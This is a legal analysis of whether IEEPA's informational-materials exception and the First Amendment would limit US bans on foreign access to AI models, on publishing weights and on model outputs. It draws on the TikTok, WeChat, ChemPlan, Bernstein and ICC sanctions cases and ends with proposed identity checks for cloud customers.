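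Officials can also improve their chances under Nichols's test by leaving any mention of propaganda out of the president's order and the department's memorandum, because he drew the government's goals from those documents. But the effect test is hard to apply, because almost any sanction on a company that handles information will restrict some of it, and "tangential" gives a judge little help in deciding how much is too much.

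Suppose the president orders American cloud companies to stop running a powerful model for foreign customers, because the model is unusually good at breaking into computers. The order would also cut those customers off from the model's translations, summaries and legal advice. If that output counts as information, the order would probably fail Beetlestone's test.

Under Nichols's test, the result would depend on how officials described the danger. If they feared that the model would explain to foreign hackers how to carry out an attack, they would be trying to stop the export of information, and acting through cloud companies would not avoid the ban. If they feared that the model would carry out the attack itself, the case would be more like that of the newspaper that smuggles drugs, because the government would be trying to prevent break-ins and the loss of translations would be incidental.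 Officials would probably fear both, and Nichols held in December that a permissible goal does not excuse another that the Act forbids.

Officials who want to use the import ban to keep out a Chinese chatbot might mention that it repeats the Chinese government's views on Taiwan or Tiananmen Square. That would give its developer the argument that defeated the TikTok bans.

### How the appeals ended

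The government appealed Nichols's September ruling in October and Beetlestone's in November. The appeals court in Washington heard the first case on 14 December 2020. According to Bloomberg's *TikTok Appellate Judges Signal Skepticism of Trump's Ban on App* (2020), Judge Patricia Millett told the government's lawyer that he was relying on "a fairly narrow definition of indirect regulation". Judge Judith Rogers said the government's justification seemed to "fly in the face" of what Congress had written. The third judge did not speak during the questioning.

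The court never ruled. On 9 June 2021, Biden's *Executive Order 14034* (2021) revoked Trump's order and set up a broader review of apps connected to foreign adversaries. Commerce withdrew its list of banned transactions a week later. Its notice, the Federal Register's *Rescission of Identification of Prohibited Transactions With Respect to TikTok and WeChat* (2021), confirms that courts had blocked every ban before it took effect. In July both appeals courts dismissed the government's appeals at its request, according to Reuters' *U.S. appeals courts dismiss government's appeals of TikTok rulings* (2021). TikTok dropped its suit on 21 July, as PacerMonitor's docket for *TikTok Inc. et al v. Trump et al* shows. The separate WeChat case, which centered on the First Amendment, ended that August. In 2024 Congress passed a new law to force a change in TikTok's ownership, and IEEPA's exceptions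 do not apply to it.

The three rulings are preliminary predictions by trial courts and do not bind later judges. Beetlestone's prediction was formally the more cautious, because courts in her circuit require only a chance of success "significantly better than negligible", which can be below 50 percent. But her language was much firmer than that standard requires, and she called the government's reading "clearly incorrect".

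The rulings are still the best guide to how a court would treat an order against an online service. Two judges reached the same result through different reasoning, and two of the three appeal judges who heard the government's case seemed inclined to agree with them. The end of judicial deference to agencies in 2024 does not affect the two judges' reasoning, because both interpreted the exception for themselves. But it weakens *Walsh*, the government's best precedent, which relied on deference to the Treasury. *Walsh* still binds trial judges in Washington, D.C., but a judge in California now has less reason to find it persuasive.

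### From users' videos to generated text

A chatbot that runs on American servers and answers a customer in Germany resembles TikTok in the respects that mattered most in 2020. It sends words and pictures across a border, and it depends on other companies for hosting and distribution. If its answers count as information, the government could not avoid the exception by giving its orders to those companies instead of the developer.

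TikTok, however, mostly delivered videos that other people had made, whereas an AI service produces the text it sends. That difference alone should not take a service outside the exception. News agencies employ reporters to write much of what they transmit, and Nichols described the *New York Times* as a medium for "making and transmitting" news.

The difference matters more for the "fully created" rule. TikTok could argue that many of its videos were finished before they reached the app, but a chatbot's answer does not exist until somebody asks for it, so a developer would have to show that the rule is invalid or does not apply to its service. Nichols's December opinion would help the developer's case, but *Amirnazmi* would hurt it in the states where that decision is binding.

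Beetlestone's distinction between mass-produced and custom-made information raises a similar problem. Millions of people can watch the same video, but a chatbot usually writes its answer to one person's instructions. The government would say that this is the bespoke work the Third Circuit allowed the Treasury to regulate. The developer could reply that the distinction depends on how much a restriction harms the general exchange of information. Cutting off a service with hundreds of millions of users would do a lot of harm, even if every user saw different answers.

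The exception for personal communications would probably help an AI developer much less than it helped TikTok. Nichols disregarded TikTok's profits because TikTok only carried messages between other people. A chatbot is itself a participant in the conversation, so a subscriber's monthly fee looks like a transfer of value between the participants. A free user pays no fee, but their conversations may still fall outside the exception. Congress wrote it in 1977 with letters, telegrams and telephone calls in mind, all of which have a person at both ends.

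## Whether AI models and their outputs count as informational materials

Suppose a customer in Germany pays an American developer for a chatbot and asks it to translate a contract. The model's weights stay on a server in Virginia, which sends back a German text. An order could restrict the weights, the text or the customer's access to the service, and the informational-materials exception may apply differently to each. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) distinguishes the same three things for export controls and finds weights the easiest to regulate because they are the technology itself. That ranking doesn't carry over to IEEPA, because the president can't use IEEPA to restrict something that counts as information.

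In June 2026, the government restricted two Anthropic models. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, a Harvard Law Review essay on one of them, describes the model and its outputs as "arguably informational materials". Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, has made that argument in court. The argument for protection has different premises for weights, outputs and access.

### Weights

A developer who wanted to publish a model's weights despite a ban could argue as follows:

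1. The exception protects any information, in any format.
2. Weights are information, because they are a file of numbers that records what the model learned in training.
3. Posting the file on a public website exports it, since people abroad can download it.
4. The carve-back for export-controlled items does not apply.
5. The president therefore cannot use IEEPA to stop publication.

The Justice Department's 2025 data rule, 28 C.F.R. part 202, contradicts the first premise by limiting the exception to "expressive material". In its 2024 proposal, the department described non-expressive data as "not intended to communicate any idea". It relied on the principle that a general word takes its meaning from the words around it. It also noted that the 1988 list ended with "other informational materials", which suggests that unlisted materials must resemble the listed ones.

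The ACLU (2024), a civil liberties organisation, objected that this reading makes the word "information" redundant, and that the storage media on the list need not hold anything expressive. It also thought the line between functional data and expression would be unworkable. For example, reporters had used location records from data brokers to trace visitors to a convicted sex trafficker's island, and it is hard to say when such records become expression.

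The department answered in the Federal Register that Congress wanted to advance First Amendment principles without importing all of First Amendment law. On that view, data could be speech under the Constitution and still fall outside the exception. This is a reasonable account of Congress's aim, but the ACLU has the better reading of the text. The department's account doesn't explain why Congress added "information" in 1994, and part of its argument depends on the word "other", which the same amendment removed.

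The government would also deny that weights are information in any useful sense. A person who opens the file sees billions of numbers and learns nothing from them. A computer combines the numbers with a user's request to produce an answer, so the file works more like a machine part than a book. The developer could reply that nobody can read a phonograph record or a CD-ROM without a machine either, and Congress listed both. The comparison is imperfect, because a record player plays back a song that musicians recorded, while a model can write a sentence that nobody put into the file. Some researchers study weights to learn how a model works, but most people download them to run the model.

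How much this matters depends on what "information" means. If the word has its ordinary meaning, a table of numbers such as a model's weights qualifies regardless of how people use it. If the exception covers only expressive material, weights probably fall outside it.

Two details of the 2025 rule could come up in that dispute. The department wrote that access to an algorithm trained on personal data is not, by itself, access to the data. The government could quote this against a developer who described weights as a compressed library of their training text, but it would not rebut the argument that the numbers are information in their own right. The department also exempted technical data needed to transmit expressive material, along with data that ordinarily accompanies it, such as the location tag in a digital photograph. A developer might claim the same treatment for weights, but the tag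 accompanies a picture that already exists, whereas the weights are needed to create the answer.

OFAC has treated software more favorably than the Justice Department has. Its definition of informational materials for the Cuba embargo, which CustomsMobile reproduces, excludes certain export-controlled items, "including 'software' that is not 'publicly available'". OFAC would have had little reason to single out non-public software if no software could qualify. This helps a developer who plans to release the weights publicly. The government could argue that the weights were not yet public when the ban took effect, though they would have become public without the ban.

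It would be awkward for the government to deny that posting weights exports them, because it has to show that foreigners would receive something in order to bring publication within the Act. It could call the posting a "transfer" instead, but a transfer to someone in Berlin is effectively an export.

The carve-back for export-controlled items is also a poor fit. In January 2025 Commerce began to control the weights of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, but the control did not cover open-weight models, as Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* notes. Commerce withdrew the control that May. The export regulations also do not apply to published software, as LawAI notes.

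Commerce could try to change this. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) warns that if the department now treats models themselves as controlled technology, the precedent could affect far more than one or two developers. A control on unpublished weights might bring them within the carve-back, if the carve-back survived the repeal of the law it cites. But Commerce could then enforce the control under the export statute and would have little need for IEEPA.

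OFAC's "fully created" rule is the developer's biggest problem with outputs, but it hardly affects weights, because the developer finishes training before posting the file and everyone downloads the same one. The rule would matter more for a model that a developer agreed to adapt for a single foreign client, as the closest appellate ruling on software shows.

### What the ChemPlan case decided

ChemPlan, the planning program in *Amirnazmi*, was also a database that broke chemical processes down into their component steps, using public sources and Ali Amirnazmi's own analysis. Its customers included Dow Chemical. In 1997 Amirnazmi sold a subscription to Iran's state-owned petrochemical company for $64,000, and in 2008 he agreed to a new $270,000 licence with the same company. He also signed preliminary agreements to supply technology for chemical plants in Iran. A jury convicted him of violating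 IEEPA, lying to officials and bank fraud, and the judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

The two sides had agreed that the jury would decide whether the exception covered ChemPlan, and that prosecutors had to prove beyond a reasonable doubt that it did not. The jury gave no reasons for its verdict, so the Third Circuit couldn't tell whether the jurors thought that ChemPlan was not informational material at all, or that it was not "fully created" when he sold it. The court upheld the convictions on the second ground. It observed that software can qualify under OFAC's Iran rules, and it did not hold that software is too functional for the exception.

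A technician testified that each ChemPlan package was adapted to the buyer's industry, and Amirnazmi had offered to adapt the program further for the Iranians. This evidence fits the court's distinction between mass-produced and custom-made information. There was also evidence that users could enter their own data and get customised reports. If that were enough to make a program unfinished, every spreadsheet program would be unfinished too, because it also produces new results for each user.

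The Third Circuit deferred to both OFAC and the jury. It asked whether OFAC's rule was a "permissible" reading of the statute, a test the Supreme Court later ended in *Loper Bright*. It then asked only whether a reasonable jury could have found ChemPlan unfinished. Another jury could reach a different verdict about another program, and a court outside the Third Circuit could reject OFAC's rule.

A developer can distinguish published weights from ChemPlan fairly easily, since nobody tailors the weights to a buyer. A chatbot subscription is much closer to ChemPlan because the subscriber, like the Iranian company, pays for a tool that turns their own inputs into something new.

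### Outputs

The argument for protecting what a model produces runs like this:

1. Text and pictures are the kinds of thing Congress listed.
2. They are information whoever or whatever composed them.
3. Sending them to a customer abroad exports them.
4. It doesn't matter that they did not exist until the customer asked.
5. The president therefore cannot use IEEPA to stop a developer from sending them.

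AI-generated stories, translations and pictures closely resemble Congress's examples. In the TikTok litigation, the government didn't dispute that users' posts were informational. Outputs used mainly to make a computer do something resemble Congress's examples less closely.

On authorship, the government could borrow the Justice Department's test and argue that nobody intended to communicate the particular idea in a chatbot's answer. But the statute mentions neither authors nor intentions, and the government's own export rules also weaken the argument. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* explains that those rules define controlled technology by its content, regardless of whether an engineer or an AI model wrote it. The rules define "technology" as certain kinds of "information", so it would be odd for officials to control an answer as information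 and then deny that it is information when the developer claims the exception.

It is hard to dispute that an answer sent to Germany crosses a border. The difficulty is the "fully created" rule. If the relevant transaction is the subscription, none of the answers exists when the customer signs up, and even if each request is a separate transaction, the answer is created a few seconds too late. OFAC's exemption for prepaid magazine subscriptions is a partial parallel, but every reader gets the same magazine. Just Security makes a similar point about export rules, arguing that a chatbot's reply is individual content for one recipient and not a publication.

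Most outputs therefore fall outside the exception if OFAC's rule is valid, but inside it if a court rejects the rule or limits it to work that people do for a particular buyer. Other factors could also matter, as three requests show.

If a customer in Berlin asks an AI model for a novel, the finished text is as expressive as anything on Congress's list, so the government would have only the "fully created" rule to rely on. Under that rule, strangely, an American could request the same novel and email it to Berlin once it was finished, but the customer in Berlin could not request it directly. A judge not bound by a precedent such as *Amirnazmi* would have good reason to reject that result, particularly as the developer may be paid the same monthly fee whether or not the customer requests a novel.

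A chemistry explanation is harder to classify because it is technical. If the customer asks how soap forms, the model produces roughly what a textbook contains. A textbook is a publication, and the explanation plainly communicates ideas, so even the Justice Department's test should not exclude it merely for being technical. If the customer asks how to make an ingredient for a nerve agent, the answer may match technology that Commerce controls to stop the spread of chemical weapons. In that case, the exception would not protect the answer if the carve-back, which was written for such exports, still works.

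A model can combine scattered facts into guidance that nobody has published, as Just Security notes, so it isn't enough for the developer to reply that the model learned its chemistry from public sources. The Law Reform Institute, a research group, asked plain questions of models from four American developers. With help from an arms-export expert, it judged that every model produced information that would probably count as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check whether the answers were right. The arms-export rules also don't depend on IEEPA, so the finding is more relevant to how often models produce sensitive information than to how far the president's emergency powers extend.

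Advice on a customer's own factory falls between the soap and nerve agent examples. A long exchange about why a particular reactor keeps overheating resembles consulting, which OFAC's rules treat as a service. The Department of Justice also cites the prosecution of Virgil Griffith, an American programmer who spoke about cryptocurrency at a conference in North Korea in 2019. A judge let the case proceed in 2021, and Griffith later pleaded guilty. Explaining something can evidently violate sanctions, at least when the explanation serves a sanctioned government's particular needs.

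Working exploit code, a program that uses a flaw in somebody's software to break in, has the weakest claim to being informational material. It communicates an idea to a security researcher who reads it to understand the flaw, but the customer who asked for it may only want to run it. Rozenshtein thinks the export rules arguably cover outputs that help people develop or use controlled hacking tools, so the carve-back might also apply. If the customer also named the system to attack, the code would be made to order in the way *Amirnazmi* describes. The government would probably win on such code, but it would have a harder time with a general demonstration of a flaw that researchers had already published. Whether the Constitution protects code is a separate question.

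### Remote access

A developer cut off from its foreign customers would want to treat access and answers as the same thing:

1. A remote customer receives the model's answers and no copy of the model.
2. The answers are information.
3. A ban on access stops every answer from reaching the customer.
4. The exception forbids indirect regulation of information as well as direct regulation.
5. The ban therefore breaks the exception.

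The government would say that customers receive much more than answers. They also get access to expensive computers, and many now use models as agents that edit files, run programs and operate other software for hours. As the Harvard Law Review essay notes, OFAC's Russia sanctions already restrict certain "cloud-based services". Commerce has also traditionally classed cloud computing as a service.

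A service can still fall under the informational-materials exception, since Congress protected news wire feeds, which are also a service. A court would need to look at what the customer gets. Someone who asks for a translation wants the text, and the computing is only the means of producing it. But when a customer tells an agent to reorganise a company's servers, the main product is the work itself, and any report the agent writes is secondary. An order that barred foreigners from using a model to run programs but let them ask it questions would therefore be much easier to defend than a complete ban.

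The argument that a ban on access indirectly regulates information depends on treating a model's answers as information, which is subject to the same disputes over outputs. If the "fully created" rule excludes those answers from the exception, the ban does not indirectly regulate anything the exception protects.

If a model's answers are protected, a ban on access to the model would almost certainly fail the effect test from the TikTok cases, because it would block all of those answers. Under the test that looks at officials' goals, the result would again depend on how officials had described the danger.

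The government might also argue that remote access exports nothing, so an exception for "exportation" cannot protect it. Commerce has not usually treated foreign use of American online software as an export, which is why, according to Rozenshtein, the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. But although the model stays in Virginia, the translation it produces goes to Germany. A developer can therefore resist an export control by arguing that it has not exported the model, and consistently claim the IEEPA exception by arguing that it does export information.

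### The foreign-access ban and the weights ban

The exception probably prevents the government from applying the foreign-access ban to a general-purpose chatbot's customers abroad. Most of what they receive is ordinary text, and the government's main counterargument relies on an agency rule that fits the statute poorly and to which courts no longer automatically defer. This conclusion is moderately firm in California and Washington, D.C. In courts bound by *Amirnazmi*, the government has the advantage, and the developer would need a judge to read that case as narrowly as Judge Beetlestone did for the TikTok users. The testing condition would face the same obstacle as an outright ban.

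The ban would be legally safer if officials narrowed it to exploit code, controlled weapons information and agents that act on other people's computers. Developers already try to filter dangerous requests, so such an order is practical, but it would depend on filters that determined users can often get around. Officials who distrusted the filters would want to cut off access completely, which is the kind of ban most likely to violate the exception.

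The ban would also cover foreigners inside the United States, where the exception may not help because it protects only imports and exports. When a French student in Boston gets an answer from a server in Virginia, nothing crosses a border. This might still count as an export under export-control rules, but those rules rest on a different statute. The student's contract with the developer supplies the foreign interest IEEPA requires. The developer would probably have to rely on the First Amendment to keep serving such users.

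The law also leans against the government on the weights ban, but only slightly. The text favours the developer, since weights are data in a finished, standard form, and OFAC's own wording implies that public software can be informational. But software is not on Congress's list, and the claim that weights are machinery rather than information will appeal to a judge who fears what the model can do. The TikTok rulings are less help here than with outputs, because everyone in those cases agreed that videos were informational.

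A judge may refuse a preliminary injunction against a ban on publishing model weights even if they think the developer is slightly more likely to be right about the statute. If the ban is suspended, the developer can publish the weights the same day, and no later ruling will bring the copies back. Suspending a ban on remote access is easier to reverse, because the developer can cut off its foreign customers again if the government later wins.

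## First Amendment limits, from WeChat to the TikTok divestiture law

The informational-materials exception is an ordinary statute, so Congress can narrow or repeal it. In 2023, after the TikTok rulings, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the DATA Act on a party-line vote. The bill would have removed sensitive personal data from the exception. The RESTRICT Act, a Senate bill from the same year, would have left the exception alone but given the Commerce Department a separate power over foreign technology. Neither bill became law.

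If a similar bill passed, or if courts decided that the exception does not cover AI, developers and their customers would have to rely on the First Amendment, which forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Congress cannot remove that protection by passing a law, but it works differently. Where the exception applies, the president has no power under IEEPA, however great the danger. Under the First Amendment, a judge weighs the danger against the harm to speech, usually with one of two tests:

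- **Strict scrutiny** applies to restrictions based on what speech says. The government must prove that the restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses.
- **Intermediate scrutiny** applies to restrictions that are neutral about content. The government needs an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, and it must not burden substantially more speech than necessary.

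### WeChat's users go to court

On the day he acted against TikTok in August 2020, Trump issued a similar order against WeChat, a messaging, social media and payment app owned by the Chinese company Tencent. The Commerce Department's bans were similar to those for TikTok but also covered payments through the app. The Commerce Secretary said that "for all practical purposes" WeChat would shut down in the United States.

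A group of American users sued in San Francisco. Much of their evidence was about why they couldn't switch to another app. China blocks Facebook, WhatsApp and Twitter, so WeChat was often their only link to people there, and many of its 19 million regular American users knew little English. Elaine Peng, who ran a mental health charity for Chinese speakers, used the app to reach more than 400 people, most of whom were elderly or knew little English. She had tried for about a month to move them to other apps and found that most couldn't switch.

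In *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump* (2020), Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked the bans nationwide on 19 September, the day before they were due to start. She relied on an easier standard available to courts in the Ninth Circuit, which allows an injunction when plaintiffs raise "serious questions" about the law and would suffer much more than the other side from waiting. She did not find that the users would probably win.

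Beeler thought the bans might amount to a prior restraint, which stops speech before it happens instead of punishing it afterwards. The government replied that intermediate scrutiny should apply because it was indifferent to what people said on WeChat. She found serious questions under that test too. The government had shown that China's activities threatened national security, but had offered "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for every American user would address the threat. There were also obvious alternatives, such as keeping the app off government devices, as Australia had done.

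The users also made a claim under IEEPA, but they relied on its exception for personal communications, not the one for informational materials. Beeler's order therefore does not address whether the informational-materials exception protects an online service. She could not conclude from the record that the users' IEEPA claim would probably succeed. Eight days later, Judge Nichols accepted the personal-communications exception in TikTok's case.

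The U.S. government (2020) asked the appeals court to suspend the injunction, arguing that Commerce had restricted only dealings between businesses and had not banned current users from the app. But its filings revealed that Tencent had offered to create an American version of WeChat, store users' data with an American cloud company and let outsiders review its source code. Commerce had insisted on a complete sale, according to the plaintiffs' account, the U.S. WeChat Users Alliance's *Ninth Circuit Denies Government's Latest Attempt to Ban WeChat* (2020). Beeler refused to suspend her order on 23 October. Three days later a three-judge appeals panel also refused, because the government had not shown that it would suffer imminent, irreparable injury during the appeal.

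The WeChat users' evidence about substitutes would have been irrelevant under the informational-materials exception, which applies even if people can easily get the information elsewhere. AI customers would struggle to produce similar evidence for a First Amendment claim, because most of them could keep using the previous version or a competitor's model if the government held back a new one. Unlike the exception, the First Amendment also covers speech that never crosses a border, generally including the speech of a foreign student in Boston.

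### Why the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act. The act barred American companies from providing the services that distribute, maintain or update TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business within 270 days. These prohibitions resembled Commerce's from 2020, but Congress itself had written them into law.

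The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in *TikTok Inc. v. Garland* (2025), a week after hearing the case and two days before the ban was due to begin. The Court assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied. It chose intermediate scrutiny because the law was aimed at Chinese control of the company and TikTok could not avoid the ban by changing the app's content.

The government gave two reasons for the law. The Court accepted the first, which was to stop China from collecting sensitive data about 170 million American users. TikTok could read a consenting user's phone contacts, including the names and photographs of people who had never joined. The second reason was that China might secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The Court did not decide whether this reason was legitimate, because it concluded that Congress would have passed the law over data collection alone.

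TikTok argued that China was unlikely to use the company to gather intelligence and that milder measures, such as limits on data sharing, would be enough. The justices answered that Congress may act on reasonable predictions and that a content-neutral law does not have to be the least restrictive option. This reasoning weakens Beeler's ruling, which relied partly on the availability of milder alternatives and on the lack of specific evidence about WeChat.

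A president defending an IEEPA order could use some of this reasoning, but he would lack much of what persuaded the Court. The Court deferred to Congress's judgment, which followed years of investigation and failed negotiations with ByteDance. It also stressed the "inherent narrowness" of its decision. TikTok's size, its exposure to Chinese control and the sensitivity of its data together justified treating it differently, and a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis. Justice Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, doubted that the law was content-neutral. He also welcomed the Court's refusal to consider the government's secret evidence.

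Mixed motives are less of a problem for the government under this ruling than under Nichols's reading of IEEPA. He held that a lawful goal does not excuse one that the Act forbids, whereas the TikTok law survived because Congress would have passed it for the lawful goal alone. If officials banned a Chinese chatbot over both data collection and propaganda, the ban might therefore violate IEEPA but not the Constitution.

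A chatbot that runs on servers in China raises data concerns fairly close to TikTok's, since people tell chatbots about their health, work and families. The data argument is much weaker for Chinese model weights that an American company runs on its own servers, and it does not apply to American developers. The 2024 law also lets the president designate other apps controlled by a foreign adversary, but only from companies whose apps let users generate, share and view content. An ordinary chatbot may not qualify, because its users don't normally see one another's conversations.

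American users would be better placed than a Chinese developer to challenge an import ban. In *Garland* the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. But Americans have a right to receive foreign speech. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that required people to ask the post office before it would deliver communist propaganda sent from abroad.

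### Are code and chatbot answers speech?

A developer cannot use any of these tests until it shows that the government is restricting speech. The most useful precedents for published software come from the encryption disputes of the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export strong encryption software and treated posting it online as an export. The licence requirement rested on IEEPA for part of that time.

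Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish its source code, the version of a program that people write and read, but the government required a licence. In *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice* (1999), a Ninth Circuit panel held that the code was speech because cryptographers use it to explain their ideas to one another. It found the licence requirement an unlawful prior restraint because officials had no firm deadline for a final decision and applicants had no adequate way to challenge a refusal in court. The Ninth Circuit then withdrew the opinion so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules in 2000 and the rehearing never took place. Developers can still use the opinion's reasoning, but it is not binding precedent.

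Later rulings gave code less protection. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is speech but called for intermediate scrutiny, because code also makes computers do things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred a hacker magazine from posting a program for unlocking DVDs. It reasoned that the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

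Whether or not model weights count as information under IEEPA, they have a weaker claim to First Amendment protection than Bernstein's code, which people could read to learn his method. The *Bernstein* panel expressly left open whether code that only machines read is protected. A developer could still argue that publishing weights shares a scientific result that other researchers examine and build on. A court would probably give weights some protection and apply intermediate scrutiny, as in *Corley*. Under that standard, the fact that published weights cannot be recalled would help the government.

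A chatbot's answers look more like ordinary speech, but it is harder to say who is speaking. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company after her 14-year-old son killed himself. The company argued that the First Amendment protected what its chatbot had told him. Judge Anne Conway, a federal trial judge in Florida, declined at that early stage to hold that the output was speech, because the company had not explained why words assembled by a language model should count. She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett had similarly questioned, in a 2024 case about social media, whether a platform expresses itself when it lets an AI tool decide which posts to remove.

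Developers can reasonably argue that their control over a model resembles an editor's control over a newspaper, because they write detailed guidance about how it should respond and train it accordingly. But they can't foresee most of its answers, and no one at the company chooses the words. Users' rights are a safer basis for a First Amendment claim. Someone who uses a chatbot to draft a speech or translate a pamphlet is producing her own speech with a tool, and the Constitution limits how far the government can interfere with such tools. In 1983, for instance, the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers use.

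### Sanctions on advice to a foreign court

Recent cases about the International Criminal Court (ICC) show how judges apply the First Amendment to an IEEPA order. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the court's prosecutor over its investigations of American and Israeli personnel. The order also forbade Americans to provide "funds, goods, or services" for the benefit of anyone sanctioned, without specifying whether services included legal advice.

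Matthew Smith had given the prosecutor's office evidence of atrocities against the Rohingya in Myanmar, and Akila Radhakrishnan had advised it on sexual violence in Afghanistan. Both stopped for fear of prosecution. In *Smith v. Trump* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine granted them a preliminary injunction, finding that the order probably failed even intermediate scrutiny. The government wanted to protect Americans and their allies from prosecution, but it had banned all services to the prosecutor, including help with cases that involved neither. Twelve days later, in *Rona v. Trump* (2025), Judge Jesse Furman in New York held that the order restricted two law professors' speech because of its content. He applied strict scrutiny and permanently barred officials from enforcing the order against them.

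Neither judge decided whether the order violated the informational-materials exception. The Maine court doubted that the claim was ready for decision without evidence of how the government would enforce the order. In New York, the professors dropped the claim after OFAC issued regulations saying the sanctions did not apply to anything § 1702(b) exempts. The government could put the same language in an AI order. A developer would then have to guess which of its services were exempt and would face heavy penalties for guessing wrong. Courts worry that this kind of uncertainty leads people to censor themselves, so they are more willing to hear a First Amendment claim before anyone has been punished.

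If the danger is hacking, the foreign-access ban has the same defect as the ICC order, because it would stop harmless answers as well as dangerous ones. A ban limited to hacking tools would fit the danger much better and would also be safer under IEEPA. The testing condition might also fit much better, if the test is quick and officials license the models that pass.

*Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) is the government's best precedent here. The Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving terrorist groups expert advice and training, even when the advice was about settling disputes peacefully. The Court applied demanding scrutiny because the ban depended on what people said, but it deferred to the government's view that any such help strengthens a terrorist group. That reasoning would support an order to cut off named hacking groups, but it would be much harder to extend to every customer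 outside the United States.

The nationality of the person whose speech the government restricts also matters. In July 2025, the State Department sanctioned Francesca Albanese, an Italian lawyer and United Nations expert, for urging the International Criminal Court to act against Israeli leaders. Her husband and daughter won an injunction in May 2026, but the appeals court in Washington partly suspended it in June. According to JURIST's *US appeals court maintains sanctions on UN Palestine rights expert* (2026), one of the judges, Gregory Katsas, wrote that foreigners outside American territory have no constitutional rights. An AI developer should therefore base its case on its own right to speak to people abroad rather than on its foreign customers' rights.

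The government has continued the ICC sanctions. It added the court's president to the list in August 2026, and several new lawsuits were under way by then, according to Just Security's *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy*, an article by one of the professors who won in New York. Her injunction protects only the two plaintiffs. A developer that won a similar order could reopen its service to everyone, but a customer who won one might get access only for herself.

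### A total halt as a prior restraint

A total halt already exceeds IEEPA where it covers sales between Americans that involve no foreign interest. If Congress gave the president power over those sales, the developer would argue that the halt is a prior restraint. The order would block the model's answers before anyone had used it, without a judge finding any of them unlawful, and it would block harmless answers along with dangerous ones.

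If a court agreed, the government would face one of the hardest tests in American law. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop two newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War, although officials warned that publication would damage national security. The government has done better with technical secrets. In 1979 a federal judge in Wisconsin temporarily stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no higher court ruled on whether the judge was right.

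The government would reply that it is restricting the model's ability to break into a hospital's computers, not what the model says about politics or history. Similarly, a regulator that keeps an untested drug off the market is not censoring the drug's leaflet. *Corley* supports this reply, and the argument is convincing for a model that acts as an agent and carries out the attack itself.

As under Nichols's test, the government's position is weaker if officials mainly fear that the model will explain to people how to attack. In *Humanitarian Law Project*, the Supreme Court refused to treat a ban on teaching as only a regulation of conduct. If officials feared both the model's explanations and its actions, the government would need to show that it would have ordered the halt because of the actions alone.

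Even if the court accepted the reply and applied intermediate scrutiny, officials would have to explain why they needed to stop the whole release. They could, for example, have required the developer to disable the model's ability to run programs or to serve only customers whose identity it had checked. Under *Garland*, the government has some room to reject such alternatives, but the government would need evidence about this model. Test results showing that the model could break into well-defended systems, and that users could easily get around its safeguards, would be much stronger evidence than the general warnings about China in the WeChat case.

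The length of the halt could decide the case. A pause of a few weeks for testing, with a fixed deadline and a quick route to a judge, would burden speech much less than an indefinite ban, especially if older models remained available. A halt that lasted until officials were satisfied would have the same faults as the encryption licences in *Bernstein*.

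## Identity checks for cloud customers and other rules on transactions

Training a large AI model takes thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months. A developer that doesn't own enough chips can rent them from a cloud company. The US government has used IEEPA on AI development itself mainly to try to find out which foreigners rent American machines to train models. In January 2024 Commerce proposed rules that would make cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers and report those customers' largest training runs.

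### From hackers to training runs

The plan began as a response to ordinary hacking. On 1 April 2015, Barack Obama declared the emergency over malicious cyber activity and froze the property of people behind it, but investigators often couldn't identify them. Foreign hackers rented American servers for an attack, then moved to new ones before officials could obtain the records. Others rented through foreign resellers, who might not keep track of their customers' identities.

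Donald Trump responded with Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, his last full day in office. It directed the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American providers of "infrastructure as a service" to verify their foreign customers' identities. Infrastructure as a service means renting out computing power, storage or networks on which customers run their own software. The order also let Commerce restrict or forbid some foreign accounts. The department asked for public comments that September and received 21, but had still not proposed a rule when Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on AI policy, in October 2023.

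Biden's order added AI to the plan. Under § 4.2(c), providers would have to report foreigners who used their machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. Under § 4.2(d), they would also have to make sure their foreign resellers checked customers' identities. In his message to Congress, Biden linked both duties to the 2015 emergency. He did not need a new declaration, because the hackers covered by that emergency could also use a model that automates break-ins.

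### What Commerce proposed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's proposed rule, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), would apply to any American person or company that offers infrastructure as a service, including resellers. It would cover a provider's foreign branches but not its foreign subsidiaries. Commerce estimated that between 25 and 1,837 companies would have to comply. The higher figure includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, most of which don't sell cloud computing.

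A service counts if customers can run software they choose on it. An AI developer that only sells access to its own chatbot would probably not be a provider, because its customers send requests to a model the developer runs.

Each provider would need a written programme for identifying customers. Before opening an account for a foreigner, it would have to collect:

- the customer's name and address, and the places from which they will use the service;
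- the means and source of payment;
- an email address and telephone number;
- the internet addresses from which the customer uses or manages the account.

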